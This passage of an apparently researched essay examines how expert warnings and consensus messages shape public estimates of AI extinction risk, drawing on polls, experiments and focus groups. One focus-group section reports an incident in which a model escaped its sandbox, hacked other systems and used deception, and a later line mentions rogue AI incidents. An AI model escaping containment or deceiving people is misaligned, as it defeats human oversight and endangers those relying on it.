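| 40% | 33% | 22.5% |

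All three respond to the same sentence in the same way, but one becomes more worried and two become less worried. Nobody can start more than 5 points below the experts' 5%, so at a weight of 0.2 an estimate can rise by at most 1 point, but it can fall by as much as 19 points if it starts at 100%. Even if equal numbers of people started above and below 5%, the average would probably fall.

The group's average change is *w* × (5 − average starting estimate). With the poll's average of 24% and a weight of 0.2, the average estimate falls by 3.8 percentage points. The wider public would probably respond similarly, since the average estimate in the 2023 Rethink Priorities poll was 26%. The most common answer in that poll was about 1%, so the message would slightly raise many people's estimates and sharply lower others'.

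If averaging is the right explanation, nobody misunderstood the argument. People who defer to experts should move toward the experts' number, which means moving down if they start above it. The mistake was assuming that an expert figure must be higher than the audience's own.

AI Impacts released its data, so this explanation can be checked. If it is right, participants who began below 5% should have raised their estimates after reading the expert argument, and those who began above 5% should have lowered theirs. These changes would have to be compared with those among readers of other arguments, because people who give an extreme answer once often give a more moderate one the next time, whatever they read. With about 45 readers, the result could only be suggestive.

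#### Distrust and the meaning of a number

People might also have rejected the argument because they don't trust experts to predict the future. When *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* appeared on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, one reader was surprised that expert opinion was the least compelling argument there too. Another replied that AI experts had mostly dismissed the idea of human-level AI, and that their predictions shifted by 20 years when a survey's wording changed slightly. LessWrong readers know the surveys far better than most Americans do, but people can doubt forecasts without knowing these details.

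Distrust and averaging predict different results. A participant who doesn't trust the experts gives them a weight of 0, so her estimate shouldn't change. Distrust could explain why the argument failed to raise estimates, but it doesn't by itself explain a fall. To lower her estimate, she would also have to treat a poor argument as a sign that no better ones exist.

The reader who proposed averaging also doubted that people believed their first answers. He thought the world would look quite different if the median person really expected a 1-in-9 chance of extinction. Many participants may have had only a vague sense that AI was dangerous, and not known what number to put on it. Seeing "5%" could have shown them what a sensible answer looks like. Someone might remain just as worried but lower their estimate from 40% to 10% because they had learned how experts use the scale.

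Climate researchers have a similar problem, because participants who have just read "97%" may repeat it from memory or to please the experimenter. *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* addresses this concern and concludes that consensus messages do correct misperceptions. For AI, the simplest precaution would be to have people describe their worry in words as well as give a probability. If the expert figure lowers people's p(doom) but leaves their worry unchanged, it has mostly changed how they use numbers.

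The poll also asked a different question from the expert surveys. It asked participants about extinction or *substantial* disempowerment, while AI Impacts' surveys asked researchers about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Losing a good deal of control to machines might count as substantial disempowerment but not as similarly permanent and severe. A participant could therefore accept the experts' 5% and still have good reason to give a higher answer to the poll's question.

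### Reporting a median or a majority

The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues supports two short messages about extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction:

- The median AI researcher gives them a 5% chance.
- 58% of AI researchers give them at least a 5% chance.

Both describe the same answers to the same question, yet they could have opposite effects. This is a prediction, and nobody has tested it.

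Someone who puts the risk at 15% and hears the experts' lower median might average it with her own estimate. If she gives the median a weight of 0.2, she ends up at 13%. If she hears the majority message instead, she learns that most researchers agree with her that the risk is at least 5%, which gives her no obvious reason to change her estimate.

Someone who starts at 1% should raise his estimate after either message. The median gives him a reason to move toward 5%, and from the majority message he learns that most researchers think the risk is at least five times as high as he does. If both people respond this way, the public's average estimate should fall after the median message and stay level or rise after the majority message.

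The prediction could fail if readers notice only the "5%" in the majority message, because the two messages would then have the same effect. Readers might also mistake 58% for the chance of extinction and become far more frightened than the survey warrants. Even a careful reader can't work out the median estimate from the majority message, because 58% of researchers could give at least a 5% chance whether the median was 5% or 50%.

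A majority of 58% may also be smaller than people expect. In *Surveys on the Existence of Extraterrestrial Intelligent Life* (2025), 6,114 participants guessed that 67.6% of experts believed intelligent aliens exist. The actual figure was about 58%, 9.4 points lower. People who make a similar guess about AI researchers would lower it after reading the majority message. The gateway belief model, in which perceived consensus shapes people's own beliefs and worry, would then predict less concern.

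The participants in that study were unusual. About two-thirds were very or extremely engaged with science, and 95% believed in intelligent aliens. They may have projected that belief onto experts, but they guessed that only 49% of the people close to them shared it. Projection therefore depends on whom people are asked to think about, so it is risky to assume that the public's guesses about AI researchers simply reflect its own fears.

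A test could ask people to guess the experts' median estimate of extinction risk and the size of the expert majority, then randomly assign them to read the median, the majority or neither. Afterwards, it should record their own estimate of the risk and how worried they are. Comparing people who started above 5% with those who started below it would show whether the messages work as predicted.

#### Other true messages from the same survey

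A consensus message could also report what researchers want done. Grace and colleagues found that 70% of researchers wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority than it had, up from 49% in 2016. "70% of AI researchers want more priority for AI safety research" may be a better consensus message than any statement about probability. The majority is larger, there is no second percentage to confuse people, and the message is directly about what to do. But it doesn't include the likelihood of extinction, so readers might support the research without becoming more worried.

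Someone who wanted to calm the public could quote the same survey just as accurately. Among 671 researchers, 55% thought that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due, to a large extent or almost entirely, to misunderstandings of AI research. A message based on this figure wouldn't contradict the one about safety research, because a researcher can believe both that the public worries about the wrong things and that the field neglects real dangers.

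Results from a different group of experts could be more reassuring still. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of 327 researchers who had published at conferences on computational linguistics, the study of how computers process language. Only 36% agreed that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Telling people that "64% of researchers disagree" would also inform them of what AI experts think, but it might well have the opposite effect from quoting the 58%. Any finding about "expert consensus on AI" will therefore apply only to the message the experimenter chose.

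### Consensus about the benefits of AI

Communication researchers have applied the gateway belief model to AI's benefits rather than its risks. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026), by researchers at the University of Maryland, Texas Tech and Stony Brook, reports two preregistered experiments on AI that serves the public good. Consensus messages raised perceived consensus, which made people's beliefs about such AI more favourable and gave them more hope. People with more favourable beliefs and more hope were also more supportive of AI research and more willing to raise awareness of it.

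This model includes hope where the climate version includes worry, so the new experiments suggest that an encouraging emotion can have the same role in the model.

These effects were indirect, so the same caution applies as in the climate experiments. People who already like AI may accept a favourable message, feel hopeful and support research without any one of these causing the others.

How the messages worked depended on what the researchers call collective scientific efficacy, which is how well a person thinks scientists can work together. The messages worked more through beliefs among people who rated it low, and more through hope among those who rated it high. This makes sense, since agreement among scientists that AI could do good is more encouraging to someone who expects them to succeed.

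In the experiments, people revised their view of where scientists stand on AI when someone told them, as they do for climate change. This effect is the one that most plausibly carries over to extinction risk. AI is a newer subject than climate change, and many people have no settled idea of what its researchers think, which should make their view easier to change.

The later links are harder to transfer. A message about extinction would have to work by worrying people, who may respond by supporting regulation, avoiding the subject or deciding that nothing can be done. People also give up little by supporting research into helpful technology, whereas policies to prevent extinction might slow down products they use and enjoy.

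People who think that scientists cooperate well might take a warning about extinction more seriously, or they might worry less because they trust scientists to solve the problem. The experiments on benefits can't distinguish between these reactions, because believing that scientists will succeed makes good news more encouraging but may make bad news less frightening.

Pew Research Center found that experts are much more optimistic about AI than the public is. Experts' median estimate of extinction risk is also lower than the public's. If people average their own views with the experts', an accurate report of the typical expert's view would make them more optimistic about AI and lower their estimates of extinction risk. Advocates of AI can therefore use such reports more easily than people who want to raise concern about extinction.

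### Expert forecasts of job loss

The closest randomised evidence on how people respond to expert warnings about AI concerns job losses. In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, Menon and Zhang (2025) studied how 2,440 American adults responded to different dates for the arrival of "transformative AI". Three groups read that it would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a control group read no date. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the experiment took place in March 2024, and each text described experts predicting that machines could replace workers such as software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses.

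Taken together, the three texts made people more concerned about unemployment caused by technology. They didn't change support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Climate messages have also affected people's concern more than their support for policies.

An earlier date did not make the forecast more alarming. Only the 2060 version significantly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because it seemed more credible than a forecast of upheaval within two years. The averaging rule can account for this if people give less weight to experts whose claims sound far-fetched. In March 2024, participants might have given almost no weight to a forecast for 2026, but enough to a more modest forecast to change their views a little. Similarly, a message that experts see a 50% chance of extinction might persuade people less than one that gives 10%. But Menon and Zhang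 didn't test whether participants found the forecasts credible, and a significant result in only one group doesn't prove that the groups differed.

The null result on policy also does not rule out a small effect. With about 610 people in each group, a comparison of all three texts with the control group can reliably detect only effects of about 0.13 standard deviations or more. Climate messages change policy support by far less than that, so the study could have missed an effect on support for AI policy as small as those found in climate research.

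## Experiments with expert warnings about AI

When Geoffrey Hinton tells a newspaper that AI could wipe out humanity, readers learn that a Nobel laureate is worried, and usually also what worries him. If they become more worried themselves, the reason could be who gave the warning or what it said. To find out which, a researcher has to keep the text the same and change only the attribution, for instance by naming an AI scientist as the source for half the participants and naming no source for the rest.

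Nobody seems to have published the results of such an experiment on extinction risk. Researchers have instead varied the message, or the message and the speaker together. Their studies are fairly good evidence that warnings about AI raise concern, but poor evidence that the speaker's expertise is the reason.

### Whether warnings raise concern

Some critics argue that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

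Three groups of participants each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group's headlines were about catastrophic risks from AI, another's about immediate harms and the third's about benefits. A control group read no headlines. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed people's ratings.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
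| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | <0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | <0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
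| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The last column gives the probability of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and about three would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance if the headlines had no effect.

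Reading five headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one. On the five-point scale, the increase was 6–7% of the scale's range. If the answers had a standard deviation of about 1.2, which is common on such scales, Cohen's d would be a little over 0.2, roughly twice the effect of consensus messages on climate beliefs. The comparison is imperfect because five headlines are more to read than a one-sentence consensus message. On the ten-point scale, the increase was a smaller share of the range and was not significant after correction.

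The capability question was also ambiguous. It asked people how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem, so someone who gave a high rating might have believed that AI will end humanity or only that it could. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact, but their best-supported result still concerns the ambiguous question.

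The experiments give little support to the idea that warnings about extinction distract people from immediate harms. The only sign of distraction was the lower rating for the impact of immediate harms in the second experiment, and that result did not recur in the larger third experiment. People also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

Hoes and Gilardi did not vary who gave the warnings. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines shown to each group would differ in content but not in tone. The article classifies the headlines by type of risk but doesn't identify whom they quote, and the texts are in its appendix. Even if every headline about catastrophe had quoted a professor, the experiments couldn't have separated the professor's influence from that of the news itself, because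 the control group read nothing.

Another experiment with a control group varied the emotional tone of articles on catastrophic risk from AI. Johanna, then a master's student at Oxford, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or none. One article was frightening, one was hopeful and described efforts to reduce the risk, and one moved from fear to hope. The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9% called the risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who called it "extremely low" was a third of the control group's.

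All three articles also increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Neither the climate messages nor the forecasts of job loss had a clear effect on policy support. Johanna's participants read a whole article, and many seem to have concluded that regulation would work. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, though not significantly, and Johanna attributes this partly to their greater faith in regulation. She cautions that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Since she used only one article for each tone, some other feature of the texts could explain the differences.

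#### Before and after a warning

Several studies have no control group and compare the same people's answers before and after a warning. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of extinction risks, ran one in December 2022 (Otto 2023, *Paper Summary*). Ten groups of 50 American or Dutch participants each read an article or watched a video about the dangers of AI. Before and after, they listed events that could cause human extinction in the next century. The researchers counted a person's awareness as raised if AI appeared only on the second list or ranked higher there than on the first.

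Awareness rose in 26% to 64% of participants, depending on the item, and in 40% on average. But people who have just watched a video about AI ending humanity would very likely list AI a minute later, whether or not they believed the video. The measure also counts people who moved AI down as unchanged. This matters because some people change their answers for no particular reason, as the AI Impacts poll suggested.

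The study's other measure, participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century, is better because increases and decreases can cancel out. It rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Without a control group, it is still hard to tell how much of the rise came from persuasion and how much from participants politely giving the answer they guessed the researchers wanted.

Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, ran a small pilot that asked people whether their views had changed after about three minutes with educational material on catastrophic risks. 79% said they were more concerned. This is even weaker evidence, because people who were already worried may say "more concerned" just to agree with the material.

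In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard arguing that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions. Soares helped measure the effect of his own talk in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which he wrote with Kestin.

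Among the 89 people who could be matched across both surveys, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%, although 61% gave the same answer both times. Participants chose from seven bands, and the median moved from the middle of the 40–60% band to the middle of the next one up. The average, which doesn't jump in this way, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%.

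People who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The groups started with similar estimates, so the more knowledgeable people could have changed theirs just as much. They may have kept their estimates because they had heard the arguments before, and they may also have felt less need to defer to Soares. Both explanations predict the same pattern, so the table can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the speaker. The row for experts depends on two people who lowered their estimates.

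Kestin and Soares also asked about prior familiarity only after the event. People surprised by the talk might have decided in hindsight that they had known little, which would by itself make newcomers seem more persuadable.

The audience had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction. Before it began, 93% agreed with the 2023 statement on extinction risk, compared with about 40% in an earlier survey of Harvard undergraduates. People who had come unwillingly might have changed their views less, or they might have changed them more because they had more to learn. Respondents also had to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", so someone who expects governments to step in could give a high answer without thinking that catastrophe is likely.

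### Whether the speaker matters

The Observatory's ten items included a video of Elon Musk, a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie, a CNN video and a CNBC article about warnings from the physicist Stephen Hawking, and a Dutch newspaper article about a warning from a former Google executive. The CNN video was especially effective. In a comment on Otto's post, Geoffrey Miller suggested that Hawking's reputation as a genius might be the reason.

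Jakub Kraus replied that Hawking's presence could hardly explain the CNN video's effect. The CNBC article was also mostly about Hawking, and its results were unremarkable. Most of the CNN video is an interview with the documentary filmmaker James Barrat, whom Kraus considered an excellent speaker. Videos raised estimates by an average of 4.8 points more than articles did, so Hawking could seem more persuasive on CNN just because people were watching instead of reading.

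With only 50 people per item, small differences between speakers could easily be due to chance. If every item had raised awareness in 40% of people, the results for ten groups of this size would still typically range from about 29% to 51%. The highest result, 64%, is well above that range, but the lowest, 26%, is just below it.

The Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items in April 2023, again on groups of 50. Two were Time magazine articles. Readers of one by Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author, raised their average estimate of extinction risk by 11 points. Readers of the other, by Otto Barten and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, raised theirs by about 4. Yudkowsky's article was more drastic, which may explain the difference, though chance could also account for a good part of it. Academic rank doesn't explain it, because Yampolskiy is a professor and Yudkowsky has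 no university post.

Items from The Economist, CNBC and CNN, along with Yudkowsky's Time article, raised awareness in 48% to 52% of participants, compared with about 30% for two Fox News items. Participants trusted Fox News less, and the Observatory attributes the difference in awareness to trust in the outlet. The audience may have mattered as much as the outlet. The Observatory recruited through Prolific, an online platform where, according to Peter Wildeford's comment on the earlier study, 74% of participants had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. A more conservative sample might have ranked the outlets differently.

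#### With and without the pause letter

In March 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the largest AI systems. YouGov soon asked 20,810 Americans whether they supported the pause. The question mentioned the leaders and their fear of "profound risks to society and humanity". In the next question, 46% said they were concerned about AI ending the human race. Readers objected that the letter could have frightened people into that answer.

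YouGov therefore ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens on April 7–11, this time asking about concern before asking about the pause. The result was again 46%, and the share who were very concerned fell only from 19% to 18%. At first sight, a warning from 1,000 technology leaders had made no difference.

The two polls differed in several other ways, however. The second one:

- left out a question about AI overtaking human intelligence
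- first asked how likely humanity was to end for any reason, and how concerned people were about it
- asked about AI alongside eight other threats, such as nuclear weapons and asteroids
- put the question about concern only to people who did not think it impossible for AI to end humanity

Removing the letter might have lowered concern while the earlier questions about the end of humanity raised it. Support for the pause was 69% in the first poll but 61% among people in the second who got the same wording. Something other than the wording must have caused this 8-point drop, perhaps the question order or fading news coverage, and it could also have hidden the letter's effect on concern.

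The second poll also included an experiment in which YouGov randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the pause question. Support was 57% when the question didn't mention the letter, 61% when it cited the technology leaders and their fears, and 60% when it also cited critics who thought the letter overstated the risks. With about 330 people per version, a 4-point difference could easily be due to chance, so the poll rules out a large effect of the warning on support but not a small one. It also can't separate the effect of the leaders' authority from the effect of their reasons, because the question that named them gave both. And many respondents may already have heard about the letter by April 2023, so it may have influenced even those whose question didn't mention it.

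#### Executives or an incident

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) comes closer to showing what a speaker adds to a warning. Engagious, a message-testing company, held focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to register their reactions to a script. The July 2026 script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this argument fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

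In August, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of the "Hugging Face incident", in which an OpenAI model escaped from its sandbox (an isolated environment for testing), hacked others and used deception. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that risks people had dismissed as fearmongering now seemed plausible.

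The groups were not a randomised experiment. Engagious also changed other parts of the script, such as by admitting that the dangers sound like science fiction, and its summary gives no scores or group sizes. The executives also have companies to promote, so their failure with conservatives doesn't show that independent scientists would fail too. But the difference makes sense, because listeners can judge an incident for themselves, while an executive's warning requires them to trust his judgment about the future.

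An experiment on other AI risks used a design that could settle the matter. *Data for Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes the experiment, which involved 635 Chinese adults in April 2026. Each participant spent 40 seconds looking at an invented post on Weibo, a Chinese social network, about a visible or an invisible risk of AI. The post was attributed to one of six sources, chosen at random: scientists, governments, AI companies, traditional media, popular science commentators or an AI. Because Zhang varied the source and the type of risk independently, a difference in fear between readers of the scientists' posts and readers of the companies' posts would be due to the source.

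The description of the data gives the experiment's design but not its results. About 106 people saw each source, enough to reliably detect a difference between two sources only if it was about 0.4 standard deviations or larger, and most messages have far smaller effects. A finding about lesser AI risks also might not hold for extinction, where people have less personal experience to draw on and may rely more on the speaker.

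### Concern without action

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings about extinction do not get people to act, even if they raise concern. In October 2025, they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

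The survey aimed to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Participants saw four messages at a time and picked the strongest and the weakest, repeating this 15 times. Messages about jobs ranked first, those about children also ranked high, and those about existential risk ranked last. Existential risk was among the two weakest themes for most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

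This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly. It shows how much stronger one message is than another, but not whether any of them is strong enough to make people act. One message would still come first even if none of the 18 made anyone want to call their senator. The survey also recorded what people said would move them, not what they did. Even the winning theme, jobs, may not mobilise many people. In separate focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected the threat to political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

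Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk fails to mobilise "concern or action", but they did not measure whether concern changed, so their result is compatible with the experiments in which it rose. Suppose a woman rates her worry about rent at 9 out of 10, about her son's school at 8 and about AI ending humanity at 4. An article then raises her worry about AI by 1.5 points, which matches the largest average increases the Existential Risk Observatory found on a similar scale. In a before-and-after survey, she would count as persuaded. If Trippenbach and colleagues asked her what would make her sign a petition, she would still choose the message about jobs, because losing her job would mean losing her flat.

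According to *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 36% of those who rejected the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI told Rethink Priorities that other priorities mattered more. People can also worry about the risk without seeing what they could do about it. In Johanna's experiment, people who thought regulation would be effective were more likely to support it, so a warning that offers no remedy may do no more than worry people.

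Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that any of these applies to AI. Johanna's results also fit poorly with the first explanation. If people avoid reminders of death, her frightening article should have made readers less willing to engage with the subject, but they were more inclined than the control group to look for information and talk about the risks. The effects were small, however, and she measured only stated intentions.

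Support for AI policy may not depend on fear of extinction. Engagious found in July 2026 that participants backed six measures, including government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Someone worried about what chatbots do to children and someone who fears extinction can both support a law requiring AI companies to report dangerous incidents.

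### Warnings since 2023

Experts and insiders have issued many warnings since the 2023 statement. Fortune (2026) reports that a post by Jacob Coxon in September 2026 had more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's very similar post on resigning from OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about 1 million in two days. The reach of insiders with similar messages can therefore differ a hundredfold, which may matter more than how well each one persuades individual readers.

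A poll taken only after such warnings can't show that they changed public opinion, though news reports encourage that idea. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) presented that month's poll results as coming "in the wake of warnings from industry figures", but the poll was taken only afterwards, as was Quinnipiac's poll two weeks later.

The longest series of comparable surveys is a rough one. In Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the measure is the share of Americans who include AI when asked to list three possible causes of human extinction:

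| Survey | Share who listed AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| Later in 2026 | 34% |

The 2023 statement and Hinton's departure from Google to speak freely about the risks both came between the second and third surveys. Awareness rose only 3 points that year, which could be chance in samples of a few hundred people. Trippenbach and colleagues show with Google data that searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the statement appeared but soon fell back. In 2026 awareness rose 10 points, which the Observatory tentatively attributes to faster progress in AI and a summer of incidents with rogue AI systems. That explanation would fit the focus groups' reaction to the Hugging Face story. But the year also brought more expert warnings, and the survey can't separate their effect from that of the events that prompted them.

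According to YouGov, concern about AI ending humanity has grown since 2023 among liberals but not among conservatives. In the July focus groups, warnings from executives also convinced only liberals. Warnings may therefore have contributed to the trend, but so may other things that liberals and conservatives saw differently in those three years, including the politics of AI companies.

The October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and the November 2026 statement criticising Anthropic's safety record were closer in form to the 2023 statement. There is no widely known measurement of either statement's effect on public concern, though one may exist. Pollsters could test both by showing some respondents the text alone and others the text with its best-known signatories. They would need to analyse respondents who had already heard of a statement separately,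 because those people might know who signed it. For the statement on Anthropic, they would also need to ask about trust in the company, since readers could decide that Anthropic is careless without becoming more worried about extinction.

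## Trust, visible disagreement and the honesty of consensus claims

People who hear that AI researchers are worried may not trust those researchers. They may also see other researchers contradict the warning, or suspect that whoever quoted a figure picked it to frighten them.

### Trust in AI scientists

Americans think less of AI scientists than of other scientists. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, asked national samples of adults to rate climate scientists in November 2023 (1,538 people), and AI scientists and scientists in general in February 2024 (1,555) and February 2025 (1,716). The 13 five-point items covered whether the scientists are credible, prudent and unbiased, correct their mistakes, and do beneficial work. The table gives the average scores for six items, and higher scores are more favourable.

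| Item | AI scientists, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 | Scientists in general, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.83 | 3.91 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.62 | 3.56 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.31 | 3.19 |
| Unbiased in their own area | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.24 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.99 | 2.85 |
| Catch mistakes | 3.22 | 3.22 | 3.37 |

Americans rate AI scientists within 0.2 points of climate scientists on competence but 0.65 points lower on trustworthiness. They seem to accept that AI scientists are good at their jobs while doubting their motives and caution.

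To take a scientist's warning about extinction seriously, people have to believe that the scientist can judge the risk and is reporting it honestly. Orchinik and colleagues found that perceived skill mattered more than perceived bias in how people responded to the climate consensus, which is encouraging for AI scientists. But honesty may matter more for AI, because nobody can check a forecast of extinction, whereas climate scientists can point to temperature records.

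AI scientists got their lowest score for unintended consequences, but this may not weaken a warning. People who think AI scientists are unleashing things they don't understand already believe part of the warning, and their distrust would do more damage to a reassuring message. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of Americans surveyed agreed that using AI in science and technology will have harmful unintended outcomes, although 51.7% also expected valuable ones.

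Politics affects trust in AI scientists much less than trust in climate scientists. On average across the 13 items, liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did. The difference for AI scientists was 0.48 points in 2024 and 0.28 in 2025. Walter told the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which ran the surveys, that AI "has not been politicized in the U.S., at least not yet."

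This is an advantage for anyone reporting what AI experts think. In a 2014 experiment with 1,329 Americans, described in *Partisanship, Politicization, and Climate Change*, politicisation weakened the effect of a consensus statement on nearly all partisans. The advantage may already be shrinking, because liberals have become more worried than conservatives about AI ending humanity. However, the two groups could disagree about AI and still have similar opinions of its scientists.

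### Scientists and journalists

If people trust scientists more than journalists, a message about AI should have more effect when it comes from a scientist. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested this on 2,142 Americans. The study randomly assigned participants to read one of four short texts or none. Two texts described how AI could cut energy use in buildings. The other two described AI's own electricity use, for example that adding AI to every Google search would take as much electricity in a year as Ireland uses. In each pair, one text cited a scientist or a scientific study and the other cited a news article.

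Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The control group averaged 8.5. The favourable text raised ratings by 20.4 points when it cited a scientific study and 20.7 when it cited the news. The unfavourable text lowered them by 28.4 points when it cited a scientist and 30.4 when it cited the news. Only one of the many outcomes differed significantly between the science and news versions. The favourable text made people keener on AI-enabled fridges when it cited scientists. With so many outcomes, one such difference could easily be due to chance.

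The text's content mattered far more than its source. The unfavourable text, which covered only electricity and emissions, even lowered participants' ratings of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points.

However, Brodeur and colleagues changed only a few words between versions, and both gave the same figures. Readers could reasonably assume that the journalist got them from a scientist, in which case both groups were trusting scientists. The experiment was designed to detect effects of about 0.2 standard deviations, four times the effect of the climate consensus message on worry in the 27-country test, so it could have missed a messenger effect large enough to matter. Readers can also picture Ireland's electricity use without knowing who calculated it, whereas an estimated 5% chance of extinction is only as reliable as the person who estimated it.

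### Speakers who sell AI

When the head of an AI company warns that AI could kill everyone, some listeners conclude that he must be sincere, because businesspeople rarely criticize their own products. Others take the warning as advertising, since a technology that could end the world must be very powerful. Fortune's *Most Americans see A.I. as an existential threat* (2023) made the second argument after Sam Altman visited Congress that May. It also noted that Altman had openly acknowledged another danger, that new rules might suit only big companies like his.

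Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) argues that portraying AI as dangerous scares consumers but appeals to investors because it supports the idea that only a few companies can build AI safely.

How much a warning should persuade someone depends on what she thinks the speaker would have said if there were no danger. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this precise:

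new odds of danger = old odds × P(warning if there is danger) ÷ P(warning if there is none)

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is seriously dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 4. She believes an executive would warn the public 60% of the time if the danger were real. If she thinks he would do so only 10% of the time otherwise, because warnings drive customers away, his warning multiplies her odds by 6 and raises her estimate to 60%. If she thinks he would do so 50% of the time anyway, because warnings attract investors, it multiplies her odds by 1.2 and raises her estimate only to 23%. These invented numbers show how two people can react very differently to the same warning from the same executive.

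#### Are the executives sincere?

*Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that industry leaders who warn about extinction from AI are probably sincere. The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have given such warnings, while the heads of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Nvidia have mostly dismissed the risk or played it down. If the warnings were good marketing for AI, one would expect the leaders of all eight companies to give them.

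The contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because these companies have different interests. A young company that needs billions from investors gains more from sounding world-changing than Apple, whose customers don't want to be frightened by the company that makes their phones. The post also cites private conversations and the founders' past statements, which are more convincing because marketing can't explain a founder's fear if he or she expressed it before there was a company to promote.

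Executives also accuse one another of marketing. When Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because of the model's hacking abilities, Altman called the decision "fear-based marketing," according to Fast Company Middle East. OpenAI soon released its own security tool with restricted access, which suggests that such accusations can also be marketing.

An executive's sincerity removes one reason to ignore his warnings about the risk, but he could still be wrong, just as an executive who exaggerates for money could happen to be right.

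#### How much the employer matters

Research on other sciences is mixed. *Why do scientists disagree?* (Dieckmann and Johnson, 2019) describes a study in which highly educated Germans were more likely to blame a dispute between two scientists on the scientists' motives when one worked in industry and the other at a university.

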